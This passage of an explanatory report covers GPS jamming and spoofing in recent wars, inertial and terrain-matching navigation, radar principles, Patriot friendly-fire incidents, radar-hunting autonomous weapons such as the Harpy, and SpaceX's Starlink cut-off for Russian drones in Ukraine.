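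The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the assessment, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers never saw where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and nobody could explain why. Some of those shells don't use GPS, which suggests that something besides GPS jamming contributed. The officials also had a reason to stress the failures, since they spoke to the newspaper in the hope of getting the weapons fixed.

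The JDAM evidence is better because it comes from two governments. A JDAM is a kit that uses GPS and inertial navigation to turn an unguided bomb into a guided one. RUSI's article discusses classified American documents, leaked in April 2023, in which US officials worried that jamming was making some of Ukraine's JDAMs miss. It also gives the published accuracy as within 5 meters with GPS and within 30 meters on inertial navigation alone.

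Jamming made the JDAM less reliable but not useless, and its hit rate also rose and fell as each side adapted. The bombs arrived in February 2023 and initially surprised the Russians. After the hit rate dropped, the United States and the manufacturers delivered an improved version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the rate reached its lowest point in July.

Assessments of the HIMARS rockets conflict, probably because their effectiveness depends on the target. One senior Ukrainian official said they had become "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, although the same report notes that Kyiv still considered them effective. A rocket that misses by ten or fifteen meters may still wreck an ammunition depot, but another official pointed out that one aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is ten meters off.

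Jamming can also change which weapons an army asks for. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command urged its allies to send M26 rockets, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. The scatter makes up for the poor aim, but it also makes the rockets more dangerous to anyone nearby, and bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later.

All these figures are from 2023 and early 2024. The Ukrainian officials expected even the weapons that worked at the time to become ineffective within a year, and manufacturers have changed their equipment since, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the same weapons work today.

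### Attack drones diverted by interference

Interference can also protect cities. Beskrestnov's account of two jamming zones over Kyiv suggests that drones relying on GPS have trouble getting through, but official figures don't show how many. In early 2025, Ukraine's air force counted drones "lost in location" separately in its daily reports, but that count included decoys. Later that year it switched to a single total for drones "shot down or suppressed", which doesn't separate drones that crashed because of a false position from those that were shot down.

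Other governments have used the method. According to Humphreys, Russia was spoofing GPS as early as 2016 around places its president visited, probably to guard against assassination by drone. In 2024 Israel spoofed GPS on a much larger scale to defend against Iranian and Hezbollah missiles, and severely disrupted dating apps and delivery services in Israel.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the Gulf states may have made the same trade. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that they may be interfering with signals along their own shores to redirect Iranian-designed Shaheds, even though this disrupts navigation for their own ships, aircraft and delivery drivers. This is an inference by outside experts, and no government has published a count of drones diverted this way. A diverted drone still carries its warhead, so the benefit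 depends on where it comes down.

It is also unclear who caused most of the interference in the Gulf. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" the Iranians were behind the spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz, but according to his laboratory's page, both sides were likely interfering. Both views could be correct if different parties were active in different places. heise online's *Iran War* reports that researchers found at least 30 clusters of interference across Iran and five Arab states, and nobody had claimed responsibility. Analysts mainly suspected Iran, but American forces reportedly jammed signals to protect their own sites.

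### Aircraft far from the fighting

Flight data from airliners show the spread of interference. Airlines that share this data with IATA lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and 56.1 times in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. Aircraft equipment records these losses, so the figures don't depend on pilots filing reports.

The apparent leveling-off in 2025 could be misleading. The program counts lost signals, and IATA is still developing a way to detect spoofing in the same data, so an aircraft that receives a convincing false position may not appear in the count. Spoofing appears to be growing faster than jamming, based on incident reports. IATA (2026), in announcing its annual safety report, said that reported jamming rose 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, while reported spoofing rose 193 percent. Some of the rise in reported spoofing may reflect crews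 learning to recognize it.

A false position can affect other aircraft systems as well as the pilot's map. The terrain warning system may call "pull up" when there is no danger, or fail to warn when there is. The aircraft may also broadcast its wrong position to controllers and other aircraft. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers 400 km in that time, so the effects can last long after it leaves the affected area. Pilots can fall back on ground beacons, inertial systems and instructions from controllers, and IATA credits these alternatives with keeping flights safe.

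IATA names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Much, but not all, of this interference occurs near wars. BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported in June that disturbances in Latvian airspace still numbered in the hundreds. Noëth's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026) reports that interference affected dozens of aircraft over and near the Netherlands on November 9, 2026, and that jamming was suspected but not confirmed.

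### Ships in the Gulf

Ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another through the automatic identification system (AIS), so a spoofed ship also misleads every other ship that receives its broadcast. In June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off Khor Fakkan in an area of intense interference, gCaptain reported. The location suggests a connection but doesn't prove that false positions caused the collision.

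Interference grew much worse after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites estimates of about 1,100 affected ships, some of which were shown on screens as being at airports or over a nuclear power plant. At first, many seemed to be sailing in circles. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that by March 10, others falsely appeared to be heading for the Strait of Hormuz in long straight lines.

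One captain with radar and binoculars could probably still get through the strait, but it is only 21 miles across at its narrowest, and 130 to 150 ships passed through on an average day before the war. The largest ships need kilometers to slow down or turn, and Humphreys thinks few captains would take a supertanker through without knowing where the other ships are. False AIS positions can also mislead military forces that use AIS to track ships.

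Even so, physical attacks deterred ships more than interference did. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) attributed the collapse in traffic primarily to missiles and drones. By early May, JMIC (2026), a center that shares maritime security information, described the interference as sporadic and below its March level. In late August, *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that takes reports from merchant ships in the region, still described physical attacks as the greater concern.

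It is also hard to tell from UKMTO's figures how many ships are affected. Crews sent in 24 reports of interference in the 30 days to August 28, out of 618 since the start of the year, but UKMTO logged 26,358 anomalous AIS positions in the final week alone. Reporting is voluntary, and crews may stop reporting something that happens every day, while a single ship can produce many false positions. The reports and the anomalous positions cluster in the same waters, which is good evidence of where the interference is.

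The problem persisted in November. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that up to 1,000 ships a day were affected and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Only about 30 ships a day were passing through the strait in late September, so unless traffic had since recovered sharply, most of the 1,000 ships must have been elsewhere in the area or at anchor.

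The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, prohibits harmful interference with navigation signals. But it leaves armed forces room to interfere when they see a military need, as long as they limit the damage to others as far as possible, and Humphreys calls the result a "free-for-all".

### Protected receivers and antennas

Encryption is the main protection against false signals. Military GPS satellites transmit an encrypted signal, and a receiver that accepts only that signal will reject an ordinary imitation. But encryption doesn't make the real signal any stronger, and an electronic warfare expert told RUSI that a powerful enough jammer can still keep a JDAM from receiving it.

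A protected antenna detects which direction interference is coming from and reduces its sensitivity in that direction, while still receiving signals from satellites in the rest of the sky. The receiver needs at least four satellites, and each direction the antenna shuts out may contain some of them, so the protection weakens as interference arrives from more directions.

Old equipment and the cost of replacing it are bigger obstacles for civilians. Humphreys estimates that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date, and some use only one satellite system, while a smartphone uses four. Better equipment exists, but refitting a fleet is slow and expensive. Navigating with a tablet instead is risky, because the insurer might refuse to pay after a collision if the crew had relied on unapproved equipment.

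Some researchers want to avoid navigation satellites. Zak Kassas, an electrical engineer at Ohio State University, uses signals meant for other purposes, such as those from phone masts, which are stronger than GPS and spread over more of the radio spectrum. In a Pentagon exercise in the Mojave Desert, his team navigated a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometers during deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of meters. The method works only where there are suitable signals, and an army can switch off or destroy phone masts.

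### Inertial navigation and its drift

A jammer can't disrupt inertial navigation, which relies only on the weapon's own sensors. Many times a second, a computer adds up the accelerations these sensors measure to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance traveled from a known starting point. Measurement errors add up as well.

Suppose a sensor always reads slightly too high, by a constant bias. The error in speed then grows steadily with time, and the error in position grows with the square of time:

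$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{bias} \times \text{time}^2$$

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² is about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After one minute it causes a position error of 18 meters, which might not matter much against a large building. After ten minutes the error is 1,800 meters. A sensor with a tenth of the bias would reduce that to 180 meters but cost more, and a drone that flies for hours would still need an outside reference. These estimates ignore effects that matter on long flights, so they are most reliable for the first several minutes.

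Rotation errors add to the drift because the computer needs an accurate estimate of which way is down to subtract gravity. If that estimate is off by a tenth of a degree, the computer treats about 0.017 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration, which is more than the bias in the example. Good systems use satellite fixes to correct their sensors while the signals last, so the drift depends on when a weapon loses GPS as well as on the quality of its sensors.

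Drift may help explain the widest JDAM misses, which were far beyond the 30 meters that RUSI gives for a bomb without GPS. With a bias of 0.01 m/s², the error reaches 30 meters after 77 seconds, roughly the length of a short flight. But Ukraine received an extended-range version that can glide for up to 80 km. At an assumed 250 meters per second, that glide takes more than five minutes, and the same bias would produce an error of over 500 meters. Some Russian jammers also disrupted the navigation of Ukrainian aircraft, according to the assessments, so some bombs may have started from a wrong position, which no sensor on the bomb can correct by itself.

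### Matching the ground to stored images

To stop the drift, a weapon needs an occasional position fix from something other than satellites, such as the ground below. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes how Ukrainian firms have fitted larger one-way attack drones with a downward-looking camera. The drone's computer compares the camera's view with stored images of the landscape and takes its position from the best match. Ukraine's special operations forces use this as a backup when jamming, weather or terrain interrupts the link to the operator.

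Supplementing satellite navigation with a terrain map is a decades-old idea. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile carries a map of the terrain along its route in addition to GPS, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that this made it less susceptible to jamming. Russian air defenses still shot down some of the missiles.

Matching works well with inertial navigation because the inertial estimate narrows down which stored images the computer has to search, and a successful match removes the estimate's accumulated error. If every match corrected both position and speed, one match a minute would keep the drift in the earlier example to about 18 meters. But if the drone goes too long without a match, it may drift outside the area the computer is searching, and then matching can't correct its position.

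An ordinary camera sees little in darkness. An infrared camera can see at night, but it records heat, so a road or field may look quite different from its daytime image. Cloud, fog and smoke can hide the ground from both. A drone can sometimes fly below the cloud, but it then sees a smaller patch of ground and comes within range of more guns.

Image matching can also fail because of the terrain. Open water, desert and unbroken snow offer few landmarks, and a plain of similar fields may match the stored images in several places. If the computer picks the wrong field, the drone gets a plausible but false position, as it would from spoofing, even though nobody has transmitted a false signal.

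The ground can also change after the images are taken. Snow, floods and harvests alter it with the seasons, and shelling can destroy the buildings and tree lines that make a place recognizable. Stored images therefore go out of date fastest where the fighting is heaviest, which is also where jamming tends to be worst.

Even an accurate match establishes only the drone's own position. If the target has driven away, the drone will reach the right coordinates and miss it, unless an operator can redirect the drone or its own camera can recognize the target. Molloy finds that disruption from electronic warfare has already encouraged the use of autonomous terminal guidance on FPV drones.

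## Radar as a sensor, a target and a source of error

A weapon needs its target's position as well as its own. For aircraft, missiles and drones, that information usually comes from radar. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but its transmissions reveal its location, and its echoes often leave doubt about what reflected them. In 2003 that doubt contributed to the deaths of three airmen shot down by their own side.

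### From pulse to label

A basic radar sends out a short pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that returns after that time comes from an object 150 km away, half the round trip. The direction the antenna was pointing gives the object's direction.

A radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. The echo from an approaching aircraft has a slightly higher frequency than the transmitted pulse, and the size of the shift gives the speed. The shift depends only on movement toward or away from the radar, so an aircraft crossing at right angles produces almost no shift.

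A single echo could come from an aircraft or a flock of birds, or it could be random noise. The radar's computer compares successive echoes, and if several fit the path of one moving object, it joins them into a track. But the computer may swap the tracks of two aircraft whose paths cross, and interference can produce a track of something that isn't there.

The last step is to classify the track. Its height, speed, course and echo strength narrow the possibilities, but a descending jet can resemble a missile in several of these. Air defense crews therefore also use IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a coded question and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken.

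The Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A crew that looks only at the icons does not see the evidence behind those conclusions.

### The fourth-power law

A radio message spreads out once, on its way to the receiver. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. If a radar transmits power $P$ equally in all directions, the power it gets back from an object at distance $R$ is

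$$P_{\text{echo}} = \frac{P}{4\pi R^2}\times\frac{\sigma}{4\pi R^2}\times A = \frac{P\,\sigma A}{(4\pi)^2R^4}$$

Here $A$ is the effective area of the receiving antenna and $\sigma$ is the object's radar cross-section, which measures how large it appears to the radar. Real radars concentrate their power in a beam, which strengthens the echo but doesn't change how quickly it fades with distance.

| Distance | Strength of a one-way signal | Strength of an echo | Advantage the one-way signal gains |
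|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4 times |
| 3 times | 1/9 | 1/81 | 9 times |
| 10 times | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 100 times |

The echo a radar receives weakens with the fourth power of the target's distance, so doubling the radar's range takes sixteen times the power. The same law makes small drones hard to find. A radar that can just detect an airliner at 300 km can detect a drone that reflects a ten-thousandth as much only within 30 km.

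Interference from a jammer on an aircraft travels only one way to the radar, while the radar's own signal must travel out and back, so the echo weakens faster with distance than the interference does. If the two are equally strong when the aircraft is 10 km away, the interference is four times as strong as the echo at 20 km and a hundred times as strong at 100 km. The jammer therefore hides the aircraft best at long range, and as the aircraft approaches, the echo eventually becomes stronger than the interference. A drone's control link, by contrast, is weakest at the end of the attack.

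### Noise, false echoes and decoys

Noise jamming drowns out the echo. The radar crew may be able to tell which direction the noise comes from, but not how far away the aircraft is. Deception jamming, the radar equivalent of spoofing, produces false echoes, so the radar shows aircraft that don't exist or puts a real one in the wrong place.

A decoy is a real object that looks like a more valuable one on radar. Russia sends cheap decoys among its Shahed attack drones. A defender who can't tell them apart has to use ammunition on both or risk letting a warhead through. Noise may leave an automated defense without a target, while false echoes and decoys can make it shoot at the wrong thing.

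### Transmitting or staying silent

A radar must transmit to detect anything, and its transmissions reveal its position. An aircraft can usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft, because the pulse reaches the aircraft after one trip, while the echo has to travel back to the radar and is much weaker when it arrives.

Anti-radiation weapons find a radar by following the signal it transmits. The crew can switch the radar off, but then they can't use it to detect other attackers, so the weapon can put a radar out of use without hitting it. Many crews instead transmit briefly and move often, which leaves gaps in their coverage.

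A radar signal also doesn't reliably show whose radar it is. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

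### The Harpy and its targets

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) designed the Harpy to attack radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks radars. According to IAI's product page, a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. The Harpy can circle for hours, so a crew that switches off its radar to avoid attack has to leave it off far longer than it would for a missile that flies past in minutes.

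The Harpy, an early autonomous weapon, doesn't need modern AI because its target profile is only a stored description of radar signals. The ICRC counts military radars among "military objectives by nature", which are lawful targets because of what they are, so the Harpy is one of the easier legal cases. Newer weapons of this kind are harder to justify. The ICRC's law and policy blog gives the example of Russia's Lancet-3, which can attack various objects, including some that may not be military by nature.

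A radar signal is only indirect evidence of a military target. Airports, weather services and merchant ships use radar too. A seeker can filter them out if their signals differ clearly from those of an air defense radar, but some armed forces use civilian models, and some airport radars serve both civilian and military flights. Opposing armies may also own the same equipment, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Soviet-designed S-300. And a radar sends the same signal whether it is beside an apartment block or in an empty desert. The person launching a Harpy therefore has to judge in advance whether civilians could be near any matching radar in the search area while the weapon is in the air.

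Lawyers disagree about whether an operator can verify a target adequately before launch. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that this duty applies to the specific object the weapon will hit, so an operator who has chosen only a type of target cannot fully meet it at launch. He contrasts this with the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which, as he reads it, the operator must complete the check before launch. The ICRC insists that people, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful. On Sari's view, matching the signal would be part of the legal check, and the quality of the seeker would have legal consequences.

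The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to limit the targets, duration and area of autonomous attacks, restrict them to places without civilians, and require supervision by people who can intervene in time. A Harpy could meet the limit on targets fairly easily, but the supervision requirement is harder to reconcile with a weapon its maker advertises as "fire and forget".

IAI has since added a camera to a smaller version of the Harpy, the Mini Harpy. According to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), it can strike targets whether or not they are transmitting, so switching off a radar offers less protection. Janes quotes the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can call off the attack. An operator watching the video might notice civilians that a radar seeker can't detect, as long as the link to the weapon still works.

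### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the jet's descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria the computer used.

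The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have revealed the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted query but received no reply from the Tornado. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

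The missing codes may have resulted from poor communications. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning it was working largely alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board considered a fuller picture of the airspace likely to have improved the crew's chances of recognizing the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

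The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to FlightGlobal, it was monitoring up to 50 tracks, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The crew was trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it followed its rules when it fired. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

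US Central Command blamed the aircraft more than the British board did. Its investigators traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack, but listed the fault as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned the Patriot, its rules or how its crew used it.

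### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported one of the jets as an Iraqi missile, and a command center designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible. The center ordered two launches, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan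 White, was killed.

Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The Patriot's interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its own seeker to look for the missile, and found the F/A-18. He also disagrees about the order, writing that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

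In Central Command's account, people ordered an attack on a jet they had misidentified, whereas in Hawley's, the system fired before anyone had decided that it should. Hawley's account explains how a jet could end up in the path of a missile meant for something much faster, which Central Command's summary did not. But he was writing more than a decade later, and the incident supported his long-standing case against the automatic mode, which he had warned about in 1992.

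In both accounts, the reports from different crews confirmed each other less than they seemed to. Two radars of the same design running the same software can make the same mistake, and a command center that passes on one battery's label adds no new evidence.

### Trust in the system, and the odds against it

The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

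When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. Two mistaken shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. But there were only nine real missiles to shoot at, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

The board found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the links between air defense systems were too weak to give crews a shared picture. It judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

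The operators were poorly prepared to use that control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was far lower. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew formally controls it.

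This complicates a common argument for keeping people in the loop. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) calls a person who must authorize each engagement a "natural fail-safe". In the British account of the Tornado, people did decide to launch, but they had a minute to decide and had been trained to believe a symbol that was misleading.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. The Army later changed the training so that crews learned to question the system's labels, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades. He doesn't oppose automation itself, arguing that crews who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed in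 a large missile attack.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. The Navy released its findings a year later, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the strike group had treated one friendly contact as an incoming cruise missile.

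Friendly fire does not always involve a ground radar or an automated launcher. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets that March to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles.

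### Machine learning on both sides of radar

In 2003 the Patriot classified tracks by criteria that people had programmed into it. Machine learning instead derives the criteria from examples. For instance, spinning propellers and flapping wings change a radar echo in different ways, so software can learn to tell drones from birds if it processes enough recordings of both.

The other side can use the same approach to recognize radars. Traditional equipment compares a signal with a library of known ones, which works badly if the radar is new or changes its behavior. A trained model can estimate which family an unfamiliar signal belongs to. But it is trained on signals already recorded, and armed forces have good reason to keep some radar modes secret until a war.

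Learning to choose a jamming response is harder because the feedback is poor. Software can try a response and observe whether the radar's behavior changes, but it can't see the opponent's screen. A change may mean that the jamming is working or that the radar's crew has found a way around it.

Companies have begun testing parts of this in flight. РБК-Україна's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини* (2026) describes a July trial by the American firms L3Harris and Shield AI, based on a statement from L3Harris, which sells the equipment. A drone detected and analyzed threatening signals at a test range and shared the data over a network. Shield AI's software then rerouted other drones through a safe area without an operator. Another device helped identify unknown transmitters.

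In the trial the Ukrainian article describes, the drones found the signals and avoided them. They did not choose a jamming response and defeat a radar with it. This is narrower than the headline, which says that drones have begun making decisions without people, and than the article's claim that they neutralize threats. The article gives no error rate, so the trial is better evidence that the parts work together than that the software can identify radars reliably in combat.

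Learned criteria could also make accidents harder to investigate. The British board was able to examine the Patriot's programmed criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a trained model may contain no rule that an investigator can read. Like the Patriot, it would also have to pick out threats in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### Directing interceptor drones

Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones against Shaheds, partly because air defense missiles cost far more than the drones they shoot down. An interceptor's camera covers only a small part of the sky, so its crew usually needs radar to know where to fly it. The radar has to find the Shahed, and the radar's operators have to keep sending the crew its updated position until the interceptor's camera picks it up.

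Timing matters because the interceptor is often only somewhat faster than its target. Suppose a Shahed flies at 180 km/h and an interceptor at 250 km/h. An interceptor that starts 5 km behind needs more than four minutes and about 18 km to catch up. If the radar crew sends it head-on from the same distance, the two meet in about 42 seconds. The Shahed also moves 500 meters every ten seconds, so an interceptor sent to an old radar position can arrive after the Shahed has left.

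A Shahed drone flying low can stay below a radar's horizon until it is fairly close, and its small size shortens the detection range further. Defenders therefore need many radars. If one is jammed, destroyed or forced to switch off, all the interceptor crews that depend on it may lose their directions at the same time.

If the picture is clear enough, the interceptor's pilot can look at the target before hitting it and break off if the radar's label was wrong, a safeguard the Patriot crews of 2003 didn't have.

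## Satellite communications and dependence on one provider

An interceptor's pilot can break off an attack only while the control link works. For a weapon far beyond the horizon, that link increasingly runs through a satellite. Both armies in Ukraine came to rely on Starlink, a network of close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. An opponent can try to jam a satellite link, a technical fault can interrupt it, and its owner can refuse service. The best-documented link losses of 2025 and 2026 came from faults and refusals.

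### What a satellite link adds

Even over perfectly flat ground, the curve of the Earth eventually hides a drone from its pilot. If $R$ is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 km) and $h$ is the height of a transmitter, a receiver on the ground has a clear line to it out to a distance of roughly

$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh}$$

A drone at 100 meters has a line of sight to points on the ground up to about 36 km away. For a satellite at 550 km, roughly the height of Starlink's, the distance is about 2,600 km, so one satellite can connect a pilot and a drone that are hundreds of kilometers apart. Trees and buildings also block the signal less when it comes from overhead.

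Older communications satellites can also link a drone to its operator, but many of them orbit about 36,000 km up. A command takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to such a satellite and down to the drone, and the picture takes as long to come back. A drone flying at 150 km/h covers about 20 meters in that half second, which makes it hard to steer into a moving truck. At Starlink's height, the trip up and down takes about four thousandths of a second, although the network's equipment adds some delay. Starlink also carries enough data for live video, and its terminals are small enough for a drone.

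Starlink's signals are harder to drown out than those of satellite navigation. Its satellites are about 36 times closer than navigation satellites, which by the inverse-square law makes a signal of the same power about 1,300 times stronger on arrival. They also concentrate their power into narrow beams. The terminal's antenna is most sensitive toward the sky, so it picks up less from an ordinary jammer on the ground.

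### Starlink on Russian strike drones

Russian forces got their terminals through intermediaries, who activated the accounts in the names of people in third countries, according to The Insider's *No connection*. On the ground, the terminals carried drone video to command posts and helped commanders direct small groups of infantry. From November 2025, the Rubicon drone units also flew them on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made partly of plywood and foam.

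The Molniya drone has an average range of about 30 km. In January 2026, Russian crews used Molniyas with Starlink to attack vehicles on a highway up to 100 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The same month, they put Starlink terminals on a larger drone, the BM-35. The radio specialist Beskrestnov estimated its range with Starlink at up to 500 km, and a Russian blogger claimed that several had flown over Kyiv for more than four hours. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, said that drones with Starlink flew low, resisted Ukrainian electronic warfare and stayed under their pilots' control at long distances.

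On January 27, a Russian drone strike on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region killed five or six people, and Ukraine began its campaign against Starlink terminals. According to The Insider, the attackers reportedly used Starlink, but Beskrestnov thought a mesh network was more likely. On February 1, Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners and killed at least 12 people, an attack he also attributed to a mesh network. Cutting off Starlink could not have prevented every strike of this kind.

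### A speed limit, then a whitelist

Around January 31, SpaceX began disconnecting terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than a set speed. The Insider puts the limit at 90 km/h. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* cites a range of 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. SpaceX could apply such a limit without knowing who owned a terminal. But a speed limit doesn't affect a terminal in a trench, and on its own would also stop fast Ukrainian drones.

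On February 2, Fedorov announced a whitelist, under which SpaceX would serve only the terminals that Ukraine had registered. Soldiers applied through Delta, their battlefield awareness system, and civilians through public service centers. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, and only half had come through official channels. Some Ukrainian units lost service while they waited for registration. Beskrestnov, who handled the issue at the defense ministry, said the vast majority had registered in time, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*.

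Accounts date the cut-off anywhere from February 1 to February 5, probably because the speed limit came first and the whitelist took several days to take effect.

### How much the cut-off hurt

Beskrestnov called the result a "disaster" for Russia. The Russian war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level. Alexei Krivoruchko, a Russian deputy defense minister, said the loss of Starlink had not affected drone troops' work. Sladkov's account is the most credible of the three because he supports the war and had little reason to exaggerate a Russian failure.

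Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, and The Insider give most of the available numbers.

| What it measures | Reported figures | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of Russian drone attacks near the front | Down 20–40% in February | One Ukrainian commander, via The Independent and Welsch |
| Combat engagements per day | 338 on February 1; no more than 200 on any day from February 2 to 8 | Ukraine's General Staff, via The Insider |
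| Land retaken by Ukraine | Over 200 square kilometers in less than a week, or 49 on a cautious estimate | The Insider; the larger figure draws on data from the Institute for the Study of War |
| Long-range Russian drones launched per night | 143 in January; 181 in February | Welsch's count |

The estimate of 20 to 40 percent is the only one that directly addresses drones near the front. It comes from one commander on the opposing side, and Welsch doesn't explain what "effectiveness" means. It could mean the share of drones that hit something, the number of attacks, or the damage they did. Welsch's summary presents the estimate as a plain finding and mentions the commander only later.

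The sharp drop in engagements is weak evidence of the cut-off's effect. Russia averaged around 180 attacks a day in January and February, so February 1 was unusual and the following week was close to normal. Ukraine's advance is better evidence, and NATO officials linked it directly to the cut-off. But Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and some Ukrainian sources disputed how much ground had changed hands.

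Long-range launches rose by 27 percent per night, which doesn't contradict the commander. Most Shaheds fly to fixed coordinates and never needed Starlink.

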